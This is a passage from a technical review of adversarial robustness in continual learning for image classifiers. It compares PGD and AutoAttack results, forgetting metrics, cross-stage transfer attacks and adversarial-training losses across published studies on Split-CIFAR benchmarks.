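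Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than 10% in 13 cases. A separate comparison on 43 models suggests that the loss function mattered more than the step size. Average robust accuracy under the best fixed-step version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.47% with DLR. APGD lowered these to 54.00% and 48.53%. The best fixed step was a quarter of the perturbation limit, or 2/255 for a limit of 8/255, so the usual setting in continual learning is reasonable.

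AutoAttack gives an upper bound on robust accuracy too. Croce and Hein call it a minimal test for new defences. The RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's best-known robust accuracy next to its AutoAttack accuracy, since other attacks sometimes find adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) uses a search procedure to build the ensemble from a set of attacks that includes AutoAttack's components.

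### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

The CIFAR-10 defence with the zero gradients is an example of gradient masking. The model looks robust because an attacker cannot use its gradients to find the adversarial images that exist within the limit. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) describes two other ways defences mask gradients. Some include a step with no gradient, such as rounding, and others add randomness, which makes the attacker estimate the gradient wrongly.

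An adaptive attack is tailored to a particular defence. In 2018, Athalye and colleagues broke defences that block the gradient by keeping the blocking step in the forward pass and replacing it with a smooth approximation in the backward pass. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that the same trick was already commonly used to train networks with very low-precision weights. Adversarial training was the only defence that survived the white-box attacks of Athalye's group, which is largely why later work relies on it.

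A black-box attack can reveal gradient masking. It has less information than a white-box attack, so if it succeeds more often, something is wrong with the gradients or with the way the white-box attack uses them. AutoAttack includes Square Attack for this purpose. But AutoAttack runs the same four attacks on every model, so it cannot replace a test designed for a specific defence.

Mi and colleagues use the related term "gradient obfuscation" more loosely, to mean that a robust continual learner's gradients point in different directions from those of a robust model trained on all classes at once.

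### Accuracy after every task

To follow a continual learner, researchers test it on every task after each stage of training. Let $a_{t,i}$ be the accuracy on task $i$ after training on task $t$, with $T$ tasks in total. The accuracies may be clean or robust. An invented example with three tasks shows how the standard measures work:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on task 1 | 60% | – | – |
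| After training on task 2 | 66% | 70% | – |
| After training on task 3 | 30% | 40% | 80% |

Final average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row:

$$\mathrm{FAA}=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{T,i}=\frac{30+40+80}{3}=50\%.$$

Forgetting, as Mi and colleagues define it, compares each earlier task's final accuracy with its best accuracy before the last task:

$$\mathrm{Forgetting}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\Big(\max_{t<T}a_{t,i}-a_{T,i}\Big)=\frac{(66-30)+(70-40)}{2}=33 .$$

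Cho and colleagues instead report robust backward transfer (R-BWT). It uses accuracy under PGD and compares the final value with the one just after the model learned the task:

$$\text{R-BWT}=\frac1{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\big(a_{T,i}-a_{i,i}\big)=\frac{(30-60)+(40-70)}{2}=-30 .$$

A negative R-BWT means forgetting. Forgetting and R-BWT differ here in size as well as sign, because accuracy on task 1 rose from 60% to 66% before it fell. The same model can therefore have a forgetting of 33 in one paper and an R-BWT of −30 in another.

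If all tasks have equally many test images, R-BWT also reveals how well the model learned each task in the first place. The average accuracy just after training on each task is

$$\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^{T}a_{i,i}=\mathrm{FAA}-\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{R-BWT},$$

where FAA is the final average accuracy under PGD. In the example this gives $50+\tfrac23\cdot30=70\%$, the mean of 60%, 70% and 80%.

Both measures of forgetting have limitations. In the class-incremental setting, after the first task of Split-CIFAR-10 the model effectively chooses between two classes, and at the end it chooses among ten, so its accuracy on the first pair would drop somewhat even if it lost no knowledge. This drop can be large under attack. When Mi and colleagues trained a robust model on all ten classes jointly, its accuracy under PGD was 74.63% with the task label and 50.93% without it.

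A model can also score well on forgetting because it learned little in the first place. Mi and colleagues combined experience replay with several forms of adversarial training on Split-CIFAR-100, with 500 stored images. One of them, SCORE, had a robust forgetting of only 6.13 points, compared with 38.03 for ordinary adversarial training, because it had acquired hardly any robustness. Its final accuracy under PGD was 0.91%, compared with 5.66% for ordinary adversarial training.

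### The last-task ceiling

A model that knows only the last of $T$ tasks can score at most $100/T$ per cent, which is 20% for the five class pairs of Split-CIFAR-10 and 10% for the ten tasks of Split-CIFAR-100. Cho and colleagues note that most methods without a replay memory end up close to this ceiling. On Split-CIFAR-100, they tracked accuracy on the first task through the whole sequence, and for most methods it collapsed completely as soon as the second task began.

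Three of Cho and colleagues' results on Split-CIFAR-10 without memory show how this affects the averages. R-LwF-MC is the adversarially trained version of the multi-class LwF learner, and FLAIR is the method they designed for the combined problem. The last two columns are calculated from their published figures.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | R-BWT | AutoAttack accuracy as share of clean | Average PGD accuracy just after each task |
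|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 18.98% | 16.27% | −72.36 | 86% | 74.2% |
| R-LwF-MC | 40.24% | 14.77% | −34.05 | 37% | 43.1% |
| FLAIR | 43.64% | 17.02% | −22.09 | 39% | 36.1% |

Plain adversarial training has higher AutoAttack accuracy than R-LwF-MC and almost matches FLAIR. However, its clean accuracy of 18.98% is consistent with a model that classifies about 95% of the last pair of classes correctly and gets everything else wrong. If so, its AutoAttack accuracy of 16.27% corresponds to about 81% on the last pair. That pair is also unusually easy to defend because the model gives the eight older classes very low logits, so in practice an attacker can only make it mistake one new class for the other.

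R-LwF-MC's clean accuracy of 40.24% requires correct answers on at least three pairs, because each pair can contribute at most 20 points to the average. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is below 20%, so it could come from one pair or from all five.

Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. This ratio corrects for differences in clean accuracy, and it shows that AutoAttack defeats R-LwF-MC on nearly two thirds of the images that model classifies correctly. But it ranks models even less reliably than the plain average, because it puts the model that forgot eight of the ten classes far ahead. Clean accuracy alone is also misleading, since a model with no adversarial training can have the highest clean accuracy and no robustness. A reader needs both clean and robust accuracy to notice that a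 model's robust accuracy is as high as its clean accuracy allows, and needs both for each task to see which tasks the model is robust on.

FLAIR forgets much less than plain adversarial training, but the last column shows that it also learns each new task far less robustly, with 36.1% accuracy under PGD compared with 74.2%. R-BWT does not measure this difference. Some of it is unavoidable, because a model that still remembers the old classes gives the attacker more wrong answers to aim for. A model that has forgotten them only has to distinguish the two classes of the current task.

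Random variation between runs also matters. FLAIR's accuracy under AutoAttack ranged only from 16.88% to 17.31% over four runs. Mi and colleagues' results varied more. Over three runs of experience replay with TRADES and 200 stored images, clean accuracy averaged 22.42%, with a standard deviation of 7.11 points.

### The gap between PGD and AutoAttack

On Split-CIFAR-100, Cho and colleagues tested every method with both PGD-20 and AutoAttack:

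| Method | Stored images | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 | AutoAttack | Fall from PGD-20 to AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 0 | 8.14% | 4.82% | 4.73% | 2% |
| R-LwF-MC | 0 | 27.16% | 8.16% | 6.54% | 20% |
| FLAIR | 0 | 28.72% | 11.02% | 8.59% | 22% |
| Plain adversarial training | 2,000 | 19.32% | 7.33% | 7.20% | 2% |
| ER-ACE with adversarial training | 2,000 | 31.87% | 7.00% | 6.74% | 4% |
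| iCaRL with adversarial training | 2,000 | 36.47% | 9.73% | 8.20% | 16% |
| FLAIR | 2,000 | 38.66% | 17.04% | 13.45% | 21% |

(ER-ACE is a variant of experience replay that changes the loss on new images so that it disturbs old classes less.)

Comparing methods using only PGD would exaggerate the progress. PGD overstates the robust accuracy of FLAIR with memory by 3.59 points, more than a quarter of the AutoAttack figure, though the two attacks give nearly the same result for plain adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, FLAIR still outperforms the other methods in the table, but its lead over iCaRL shrinks from 7.31 points to 5.25.

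A likely reason is the number of rival classes. A model that remembers only the last ten classes has few plausible wrong answers, and PGD finds them. In a model that remembers many classes, several wrong answers may be close to the correct one. AutoAttack tries nine of them separately, while PGD increases the loss along a single path. ER-ACE does not fit this explanation well, since it has a clean accuracy of 31.87% and a gap of only 0.26 points. The training loss may also contribute. R-LwF-MC, iCaRL and FLAIR all learn the new classes with a separate yes-or-no loss for each class, and an attack on the ordinary cross-entropy may work less well on such models.

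A small gap therefore does not show that a model is good. A large gap shows that PGD-20 was too weak a test for that model, but it does not prove gradient masking.

### When AutoAttack accuracy is higher than PGD accuracy

Accuracy should be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20. Mi and colleagues published 28 pairs of results in the class-incremental setting, and AutoAttack accuracy is lower in all of them. In the task-incremental setting, where the model is given the task label, AutoAttack accuracy is higher in 25 of 28 pairs. For experience replay with adversarial training on Split-CIFAR-100 and 500 stored images, task-incremental accuracy is 17.35% under PGD-20 and 19.56% under AutoAttack. The standard deviations are about 0.1 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. For SCORE with 2,000 stored images, accuracy is 4.88% under PGD-20 and 11.97% under AutoAttack, more than twice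 as high.

One possible explanation is that the attack considered classes that the scoring excluded. In the networks of Mi and colleagues, the output layer has a logit for every class of every task from the start, and task-incremental scoring must mask all logits outside the image's own task. If AutoAttack ran without this mask, it would stop on an image as soon as any wrong class had the highest logit, and on Split-CIFAR-100, 90 of the 99 wrong classes belong to other tasks. The attack would count one of those classes as a success, but the scoring would then mask it, and the correct class might have the highest remaining logit. PGD-20 keeps raising the loss for all 20 steps, which further lowers the probability of the correct class and makes it more likely that another class within the task overtakes it.

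This remains a guess until someone repeats the test with the same mask in the attack and in the scoring. A mask also cannot explain every reversal. Cho and colleagues report two small ones in the class-incremental setting, on photographs of house numbers with 500 stored images. In one of them, FLAIR has 21.77% accuracy under PGD-20 and 22.45% under AutoAttack. APGD and PGD follow different paths, so PGD can occasionally succeed where all four of AutoAttack's attacks fail, but a difference of 25 to 3 in one direction needs a systematic cause. Until that cause is known, the task-incremental AutoAttack figures of Mi and colleagues are best treated as loose upper bounds, and the lower of the PGD and AutoAttack figures as the better estimate.

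### A label-only attack and an adaptive one

Mi and colleagues describe two further tests of their method in the *Supplementary Materials* to their paper. The method shifts the logits of old and new classes by different amounts during training, which they call logit calibration. It also selects which images to store.

RayS is a black-box attack that sees only the predicted class, without probabilities or gradients. Mi and colleagues allowed it 10,000 queries. They give the results as a "defense success rate", shown here beside the class-incremental AutoAttack accuracies of the same methods:

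| Dataset and stored images | Replay with TRADES: AutoAttack | Replay with TRADES: RayS | With Mi and colleagues' method: AutoAttack | With Mi and colleagues' method: RayS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split-CIFAR-10, 200 | 15.53% | 7.55% | 18.35% | 17.49% |
| Split-CIFAR-10, 5,120 | 16.18% | 17.90% | 21.98% | 26.11% |
| Split-CIFAR-100, 500 | 5.11% | 3.73% | 7.50% | 9.61% |
| Split-CIFAR-100, 2,000 | 5.01% | 4.41% | 11.02% | 11.06% |

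The method improved on the baseline in all four settings under RayS, which uses no gradients, so its advantage does not depend on misleading gradients. With 200 stored images, the baseline's accuracy was 7.55% under RayS, half its accuracy under AutoAttack. Either RayS succeeded on many images that AutoAttack missed, which would be a warning sign of gradient masking in the baseline, or the two rates were not calculated over the same images. In the first case, part of the method's improvement under RayS would come from the baseline being less robust than AutoAttack indicated.

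For the second test, an adaptive attack, Mi and colleagues also applied the logit calibration from training when computing the perturbations, then ran PGD-20 and AutoAttack again. This mostly weakened the attacks. On Split-CIFAR-10 with 200 stored images, accuracy rose from 19.85% to 23.99% under PGD-20 and from 18.35% to 41.76% under AutoAttack. The model's clean accuracy was 43.34%, so the adapted AutoAttack had almost no effect. On Split-CIFAR-100 with 500 stored images, accuracy was 20.61% under the adapted AutoAttack, compared with 7.50% under the generic version.

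Mi and colleagues take these results as evidence that their method stays robust under adaptive attack. They also acknowledge that calibration weakens the attack, and suspect that the perturbations overfit to the shifted logits. The early stopping described above would also weaken the attack if the model is scored on its unshifted logits, because AutoAttack would stop once a wrong class had the highest shifted logit, even if the correct class still had the highest unshifted logit.

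Each attack gives an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and only the lowest bound counts, so an attack that does worse than the generic one adds no evidence of robustness. The lowest published figure for this model is 17.49%, from RayS, slightly below the 18.35% from the generic AutoAttack. An adaptive test would be informative only if it pushed accuracy below 17.49%, or failed to do so after a serious attempt. For this defence, the test could use the same logits as the final prediction and more restarts on the old classes that calibration protects.

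### Attacks made with an earlier version of the model

A continual learner changes at each training stage, and an attacker may have an old version. In *Exploring Cross-Stage Adversarial Transferability in Class-Incremental Continual Learning*, Kim and Lee (2025) tested how much an old version helps an attacker. They trained four learners on the ten stages of Split-CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They then computed perturbations of up to 8/255 against the model from an earlier stage $a$ and tested the final model on the perturbed images.

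Their measure is the attack success rate. It covers test images from the classes of stages 1 to $a$ that the final model classifies correctly without a perturbation, and gives the share of them that it gets wrong with one:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{a\to T}=\frac{\#\{f_T(x)=y\ \text{and}\ f_T(x'_a)\neq y\}}{\#\{f_T(x)=y\}} .$$

Here $f_T$ is the final model and $x'_a$ is the image perturbed with the stage-$a$ model. Excluding images that the final model misclassifies even without the perturbation avoids counting ordinary forgetting as a successful attack.

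| Learner | Attack | Made with stage 1 | Made with stage 5 | Made with stage 9 | Made with the final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | PGD, 10 steps | 70.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 89.1% |
| iCaRL | AutoAttack | 64.8% | 64.6% | 66.3% | 92.8% |
| GDumb | PGD, 10 steps | 70.6% | 71.7% | 98.0% | 94.4% |
| GDumb | AutoAttack | 11.0% | 53.3% | 72.7% | 96.8% |
| ER-ACE | PGD, 10 steps | 84.0% | 80.3% | 79.6% | 82.1% |
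| ER-ACE | AutoAttack | 44.3% | 36.3% | 48.7% | 86.2% |
| ER-AML | PGD, 10 steps | 73.6% | 71.9% | 73.7% | 78.3% |
| ER-AML | AutoAttack | 27.3% | 32.7% | 37.5% | 83.5% |

(GDumb trains only on a balanced set of stored images, and ER-AML is a relative of ER-ACE. Kim and Lee's text credits GDumb with success rates of 0.697 and 0.836 for a one-step attack, but their table lists these figures for iCaRL.)

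PGD images made with the first model, which had seen only ten of the 100 classes, fooled the final model at least 70% of the time. Keeping the current parameters secret therefore gives little protection if an early version has leaked or was once public. AutoAttack images transferred much less well, although AutoAttack was the stronger attack against the model used to make them. This is probably because AutoAttack stops once the model misclassifies an image, and an image that is barely over the old model's decision boundary may fall short of the new one's.

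Kim and Lee conclude that attacks made at later stages transfer better. For PGD on Split-CIFAR-100, this is clear only for iCaRL, while ER-ACE and ER-AML show no steady rise. The attacks also use different images, from the first ten classes at stage 1 and from all 100 at the final stage. This may be why some transferred attacks appear stronger than the direct one.

Kim and Lee propose two reasons why attacks on earlier versions of a model work on the final one, and they tested both on Split-MNIST, a simpler sequence of handwritten digits. The first is that successive versions have similar parameters and features. The more similar an old version was to the final one, the better its attacks transferred. Similarity is the same in both directions, however, so it cannot explain why success rates differed by direction. For iCaRL, 94.1% of attacks from stage 4 worked on stage 5, but only 84.3% worked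 the other way round. Kim and Lee attribute this difference to later models having a steeper loss, so the same perturbation does more harm.

Adversarial training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Kim and Lee tested FLAIR, a version of FLAIR with stronger data augmentation, and the boundary-blending method of Bai and colleagues. A one-step attack made with the stage-9 model still had a success rate of nearly 50%. For comparison, Cho and colleagues' figures for FLAIR with 2,000 stored images imply that PGD-20 with full access to the final model succeeds on about 56% of the images the model classifies correctly. The training set-ups may differ, but by these figures a single gradient step on the previous stage's model succeeds almost as often as a direct attack.

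## What happens when adversarial training is added to a continual learner

Adversarial training reduces clean accuracy more in a replay learner than in a network trained on all classes at once, and it improves robustness less. Mi and colleagues made the most controlled comparison. They trained a ResNet-18 on Split-CIFAR-10 with four replay learners, with and without adversarial training, using three random seeds each. The replay memory held either 200 or 5,120 images. The learners were ER, DER, DER++ and X-DER, a later extension of DER that also limits how far new images can lower the logits of old classes. All robust accuracies in this comparison are for PGD-20 with a perturbation limit of 8/255.

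### The ordinary cost and the added cost

Joint training involves no forgetting, so its results show the ordinary effect of adversarial training. Clean accuracy fell by 12.48 points, from 91.81% to 79.33%, and robust accuracy rose from zero to 50.93%. When adversarial training was added to ER with 200 stored images, clean accuracy fell by 20.62 points, 8.14 more than in joint training, and robust accuracy rose by only 17.59 points.

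| Learner (class-incremental) | Stored images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss in points | Added cost in points | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | – | 91.81% | 79.33% | 12.48 | – | 50.93% |
| No protection | 0 | 19.66% | 19.34% | 0.32 | – | 15.65% |
| ER | 200 | 48.80% | 28.18% | 20.62 | 8.14 | 17.86% |
| ER | 5,120 | 83.34% | 61.88% | 21.46 | 8.98 | 27.28% |
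| DER | 200 | 62.71% | 35.79% | 26.92 | 14.44 | 16.44% |
| DER | 5,120 | 83.99% | 56.58% | 27.41 | 14.93 | 23.26% |
| DER++ | 200 | 65.55% | 45.43% | 20.12 | 7.64 | 14.46% |
| DER++ | 5,120 | 85.74% | 68.67% | 17.07 | 4.59 | 26.95% |
| X-DER | 200 | 60.96% | 34.04% | 26.92 | 14.44 | 16.82% |
| X-DER | 5,120 | 69.93% | 34.29% | 35.64 | 23.16 | 19.24% |

All four replay learners lost more clean accuracy than joint training did, at both memory sizes. The unprotected learner lost almost no clean accuracy because it had already forgotten everything except the last pair of classes. It reached 15.65% robust accuracy from that pair alone. With a 200-image memory, ER scored only about two points more and DER++ scored less, so adversarial training with a small memory left these learners with little robustness on the older classes.

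How much extra accuracy a continual learner loses to adversarial training depends on the measure. Subtracting joint training's 12.48-point drop assumes that adversarial training ordinarily lowers every learner's accuracy by the same number of points. If it instead removes a fixed share of accuracy, which was 13.6% in joint training, ER's extra loss is 14.0 points with 200 images and 10.1 with 5,120. Measured by errors, ER with 5,120 images would have no extra loss, because adversarial training multiplied its errors by 2.3, compared with 2.5 in joint training. The rise in forgetting is better evidence of extra harm to continual learners, because joint training has no earlier tasks to forget.

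### More forgetting, or less learning

Adversarial training raised ER's forgetting on clean images from 60.00 to 80.58 points with 200 stored images, and from 15.35 to 37.72 points with 5,120. Forgetting also rose for the other three learners, by between 13 and 35 points.

These figures also give an estimate of how well ER learned each pair before forgetting it. Suppose the last pair ends at 97% clean accuracy, which is about what the unprotected learner's averages imply. Then, with ordinary training and 200 stored images, ER averaged about 97% on the first four pairs at their best and 37% at the end. With adversarial training, it averaged about 92% at their best and 11% at the end. Adversarial training lowered ER's best accuracy on these pairs by about 5 points and increased the later drop by about 21.

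DER++ and X-DER forgot less than ER, but Mi and colleagues note that the DER family held back learning on new tasks under adversarial training. The published averages support this for the small memory. Whatever the accuracy on the last pair, peak accuracy under attack on the first four pairs averaged at most 53% for DER++ and 49% for X-DER, but at least 70% for ER. All three learners ended within four points of one another under attack, so ER gained more robustness than the other two and then lost more of it.

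X-DER's results are harder to interpret because it trained for 10 epochs per task, compared with 50 for ER, DER and DER++, according to the *Supplementary Materials*. This alone could have limited how much it learned. The spread of its results is also uncertain. For X-DER with adversarial training and 200 images, the main paper and the supplement both give an average clean forgetting of 25.13, but the main paper gives a standard deviation of 4.03 and the supplement gives 16.25.

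The difference between DER and DER++ is more informative, since they share most of their settings and DER++ mainly adds the stored labels. With ordinary training, DER++ beat DER by 2.84 points of clean accuracy with 200 stored images and 1.75 with 5,120. With adversarial training, its lead grew to 9.64 and 12.09 points. In Cho and colleagues' adversarial version of DER, training pulls the logits of a perturbed stored image towards the logits recorded earlier. An adversarially trained model makes more mistakes, so the recorded logits are probably wrong more often, and the labels in DER++ can correct some of those mistakes.

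### With the task label

When the model is told the task, adversarial training costs much less clean accuracy:

| Learner (task-incremental) | Stored images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss in points | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | – | 98.17% | 94.80% | 3.37 | 74.63% |
| ER | 200 | 92.89% | 84.49% | 8.40 | 44.30% |
| ER | 5,120 | 96.84% | 91.24% | 5.60 | 56.59% |
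| DER | 200 | 91.32% | 82.79% | 8.53 | 39.52% |
| DER | 5,120 | 95.67% | 89.62% | 6.05 | 53.66% |
| DER++ | 200 | 92.11% | 83.29% | 8.82 | 36.82% |
| DER++ | 5,120 | 96.13% | 91.95% | 4.18 | 54.26% |
| X-DER | 200 | 94.33% | 80.80% | 13.53 | 60.83% |
| X-DER | 5,120 | 96.94% | 82.67% | 14.27 | 64.11% |

When the task label is given, ER's additional accuracy drop is 5.03 points with 200 stored images and 2.23 with 5,120, compared with 8.14 and 8.98 in the class-incremental setting. With the larger memory and the label, adversarially trained ER still distinguishes the two classes in an old pair 91% of the time. Its accuracy falls to 62% without the label, so most of its mistakes in that setting come from choosing a class from the wrong task. Part of the difference between the settings is a ceiling effect, because accuracies close to 100% leave little room for differences.

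Mi and colleagues average each learner's clean loss over the two settings, which hides this contrast. ER with 200 images loses 20.62 points in one setting and 8.40 in the other, for an average of 14.51. They also average how far each learner's gain in robustness falls short of joint training's. They report 18.80 points for ER with 5,120 images, but the figure calculated from their accuracies is about 20.9.

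### The effect of a larger memory

Increasing ER's memory from 200 to 5,120 images, about a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set, raised its clean accuracy by about 34 points both with and without adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore did not stop ER from using the extra images. Robust accuracy rose less, from 17.86% to 27.28%.

The larger memory brought ordinary ER within 8.5 points of joint training's clean accuracy. With adversarial training, ER was still 17.5 points behind, and its robust accuracy was about half that of joint training. A memory large enough to prevent most ordinary forgetting is therefore too small for robust learning.

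Under adversarial training, the larger memory barely raised X-DER's clean accuracy, from 34.04% to 34.29%, while its clean forgetting rose from 25.13 to 38.92 points. For forgetting to rise without lowering the final average, the model must have learned the earlier pairs better before forgetting them, ended with a higher accuracy on the last pair, or both.

### A second comparison

Kwon and Kim (2023), in *Enhancing Accuracy and Robustness through Adversarial Training in Class Incremental Continual Learning*, also trained ER, DER and DER++ on Split-CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Adversarial training again lowered clean accuracy for every learner, but by less:

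| Learner | Stored images | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial training | Loss in points | Robust, ordinary training | Robust, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ER | 200 | 49.50% | 45.52% | 3.98 | 13.15% | 18.39% |
| ER | 500 | 61.49% | 58.18% | 3.31 | 15.48% | 16.68% |
| DER | 200 | 60.02% | 40.62% | 19.40 | 15.47% | 20.38% |
| DER | 500 | 72.29% | 54.82% | 17.47 | 18.20% | 18.18% |
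| DER++ | 200 | 62.57% | 50.51% | 12.06 | 16.48% | 23.49% |
| DER++ | 500 | 73.50% | 61.59% | 11.91 | 17.21% | 22.27% |

With 200 stored images, ordinary ER reached almost the same clean accuracy in both studies, 48.80% and 49.50%. Adversarial training lowered it by 20.62 points in one study and by 3.98 in Kwon and Kim's. The attack is a likely reason for the difference, because weaker perturbations during training usually reduce clean accuracy less. Kwon and Kim trained and tested with PGD using four steps of 2/255, half the number needed to cross the allowed range. Task sizes may also have differed, since Kwon and Kim list 2,000 training images per task instead of the usual 10,000.

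The four-step attack was also a weak test. Ordinary ER kept 13.15% accuracy under it, compared with 0.27% under PGD-20 in Mi and colleagues' experiments, so the two studies' robust accuracies cannot be compared.

In both studies, adversarial training reduced DER's clean accuracy more than that of ER or DER++, and DER++ had the highest clean accuracy afterward. Kwon and Kim also tested ER on each pair separately at the end of training. Adversarial training improved robustness on the newest pair but hardly at all on the earlier ones. They attribute this to the imbalance between the many new images and the few old ones.

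### Five adversarial losses on the same learner

Mi and colleagues also kept ER as the learner and changed the form of adversarial training:

- AT is standard adversarial training.
- TRADES trains on clean images and penalises changes in the output under attack.
- FAT (friendly adversarial training) stops each training attack as soon as it fools the model, so the perturbed images are less extreme.
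- LBGAT (learnable boundary guided adversarial training) adds a term to AT that pulls the outputs for perturbed images towards those of a normally trained network for the clean ones. Here that network is an ordinary ER learner.
- SCORE replaces cross-entropy with the squared error on clean images and penalises the squared difference between clean and perturbed outputs.

Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack, both in the class-incremental setting:

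| Loss used with ER | Split-CIFAR-10, 200 images | Split-CIFAR-10, 5,120 images | Split-CIFAR-100, 500 images | Split-CIFAR-100, 2,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 28.18% / 16.94% | 61.88% / 26.69% | 11.94% / 5.54% | 18.77% / 7.01% |
| TRADES | 22.42% / 15.53% | 20.36% / 16.18% | 7.59% / 5.11% | 9.50% / 5.01% |
| FAT | 33.61% / 14.81% | 54.55% / 18.91% | 11.48% / 5.23% | 17.09% / 5.93% |
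| LBGAT | 25.68% / 16.56% | 62.45% / 26.66% | 11.77% / 5.82% | 20.58% / 7.05% |
| SCORE | 48.65% / 0.93% | 51.37% / 1.10% | 16.22% / 0.62% | 30.10% / 0.51% |

SCORE has the highest clean accuracy in three of the four columns but almost no robustness in any of them. With 200 images on Split-CIFAR-10, its clean accuracy is 48.65%, close to the 48.80% of ER without adversarial training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack is only 0.93%. With 5,120 images, its clean accuracy is 51.37%, 32 points below ER without adversarial training (83.34%), and its accuracy under AutoAttack is still only 1.10%.

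FAT was less robust than AT in all four columns. Its clean accuracy was higher only with 200 images on Split-CIFAR-10. That lead of about five points may be due to chance, because FAT's clean accuracy there had a standard deviation of 6.80 points between runs.

LBGAT and AT performed about equally with the larger memory on Split-CIFAR-10. On Split-CIFAR-100 with 2,000 images in memory, LBGAT had 1.8 points more clean accuracy than AT at the same robustness, with standard deviations below 0.2 points. It had no such advantage with the smaller memories, perhaps because the ER learner that guides it had forgotten most of the old classes. LBGAT also takes longer to train, at 508 seconds per epoch compared with 356 for AT.

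With the task label, TRADES was the most robust of the five. On Split-CIFAR-10, its accuracy under PGD-20 was 51.33% with 200 images and 64.36% with 5,120, compared with 44.30% and 56.59% for AT. Its clean accuracy was 5.70 points lower than AT's with 200 images and 2.76 points lower with 5,120.

### Why TRADES gained nothing from more images

In the class-incremental setting, TRADES had 22.42% clean accuracy with 200 stored images and 20.36% with 5,120. AT's clean accuracy rose from 28.18% to 61.88% with the same increase in stored images. Mi and colleagues suggest that the harm TRADES does to clean accuracy outweighed the benefit of the extra images.

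The small drop from 22.42% to 20.36% means little, because the first figure has a standard deviation of 7.11 points over three runs. Two runs at about 18% and one at about 31% would give that average and deviation. In the *Supplementary Materials*, Mi and colleagues changed only the rule for choosing which images to store, and TRADES with 200 images averaged between 18.0% and 18.4%, with deviations below one point. TRADES therefore probably scored close to what a model gets from the last pair of classes alone in most runs, with one better run raising the average.

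TRADES's failure to improve with 5,120 stored images needs a different explanation. AT reached 61.88% with a memory of the same size, so the stored images contained enough information about the old classes. TRADES also learned to separate the classes within each pair, since it had 88.48% clean accuracy with the task label, but it could not compare classes from different tasks.

Unsuitable loss weights are a possible cause. Mi and colleagues kept the settings from the original papers, which were chosen for joint training. For TRADES this meant a penalty weight of 6, which gives agreement between clean and perturbed outputs a lot of weight relative to correct labels. In joint training, thousands of labelled images of every class balance that penalty. A continual learner sees few images of old classes, so the best weight may be different. Mi and colleagues suspect that unsuitable settings also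 explain the poor robustness of FAT and SCORE, but say they lacked the computing power to tune each method. They tested sensitivity only to the settings of their own method. Running TRADES with several weights on the 5,120-image memory would show whether the weight is the cause. The table compares these losses at their joint-training settings, so it does not show which one suits continual learning best.

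TRADES can also be unstable when all classes are available from the start. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained models with TRADES on CIFAR-100, ten times for each combination of settings. They called a run unstable if its accuracy under ten-step PGD was at least 8 points higher than under the gradient-free Square Attack. With a penalty weight of 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, no runs were unstable at a batch size of 512, seven were at 256, and all ten were at 128. Raising the weight to 6 at a batch size of 128 reduced the number of unstable runs to one in ten.

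Mi and colleagues used a weight of 6, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 32, smaller than any batches Li and colleagues tried. Li's results suggest that such small batches make instability more likely, but the symptoms differ. In one of Li's examples, an unstable run had 28.72% accuracy under PGD and 10.42% under AutoAttack, while its clean accuracy was 2.3 points higher than in a stable run. In Mi's experiments, clean accuracy collapsed, and TRADES with 200 images had nearly the same accuracy under PGD (15.72%) and AutoAttack (15.53%). Small batches may contribute to the variation between seeds, but the gradient masking that Li and colleagues found does not explain the lost clean accuracy.

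Results still varied widely between runs when Mi and colleagues added their own logit calibration and image selection. With TRADES and 5,120 stored images, average clean accuracy rose from 20.36% to 39.80%, but the standard deviation over three runs was 12.23 points.

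## How new adversarial examples suppress old classes

Adversarial training makes replay learners forget more, and Mi and colleagues trace part of the increase to the cross-entropy loss. Each training step on an image of a new class lowers the logits of the old classes, and a step on a perturbed version of that image can lower them several times as much.

### The gradient on a wrong class

For an image of class $y$ with logits $z$, the cross-entropy loss is $-z_y+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The derivative of the second term with respect to $z_i$ is $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is the probability $p_i$ that the model gives to class $i$. The first term contributes −1 for the correct class and nothing for the others, so

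$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}}{\partial z_i}=\begin{cases}p_i-1&\text{if } i=y\\ p_i&\text{if } i\neq y.\end{cases}$$

Training on an image moves each logit against its gradient, which raises the correct class's logit and lowers every wrong class's logit in proportion to its probability. The network uses the same parameters for every image, so if training on a photograph of a cat lowers the aeroplane logit, that logit usually falls on photographs of aeroplanes too.

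Suppose a model already knows aeroplanes and is now learning birds and cats. For a new photograph of a cat, it gives logits of 1 for aeroplane, 1 for bird and 3 for cat. An attack lowers the cat logit to 2 and raises one of the other two to 3. The gradients are:

| New image of a cat | Aeroplane (old) | Bird (new) | Cat (new, correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.21 |
| Attack raises the aeroplane logit | 0.67 | 0.09 | −0.76 |
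| Attack raises the bird logit | 0.09 | 0.67 | −0.76 |

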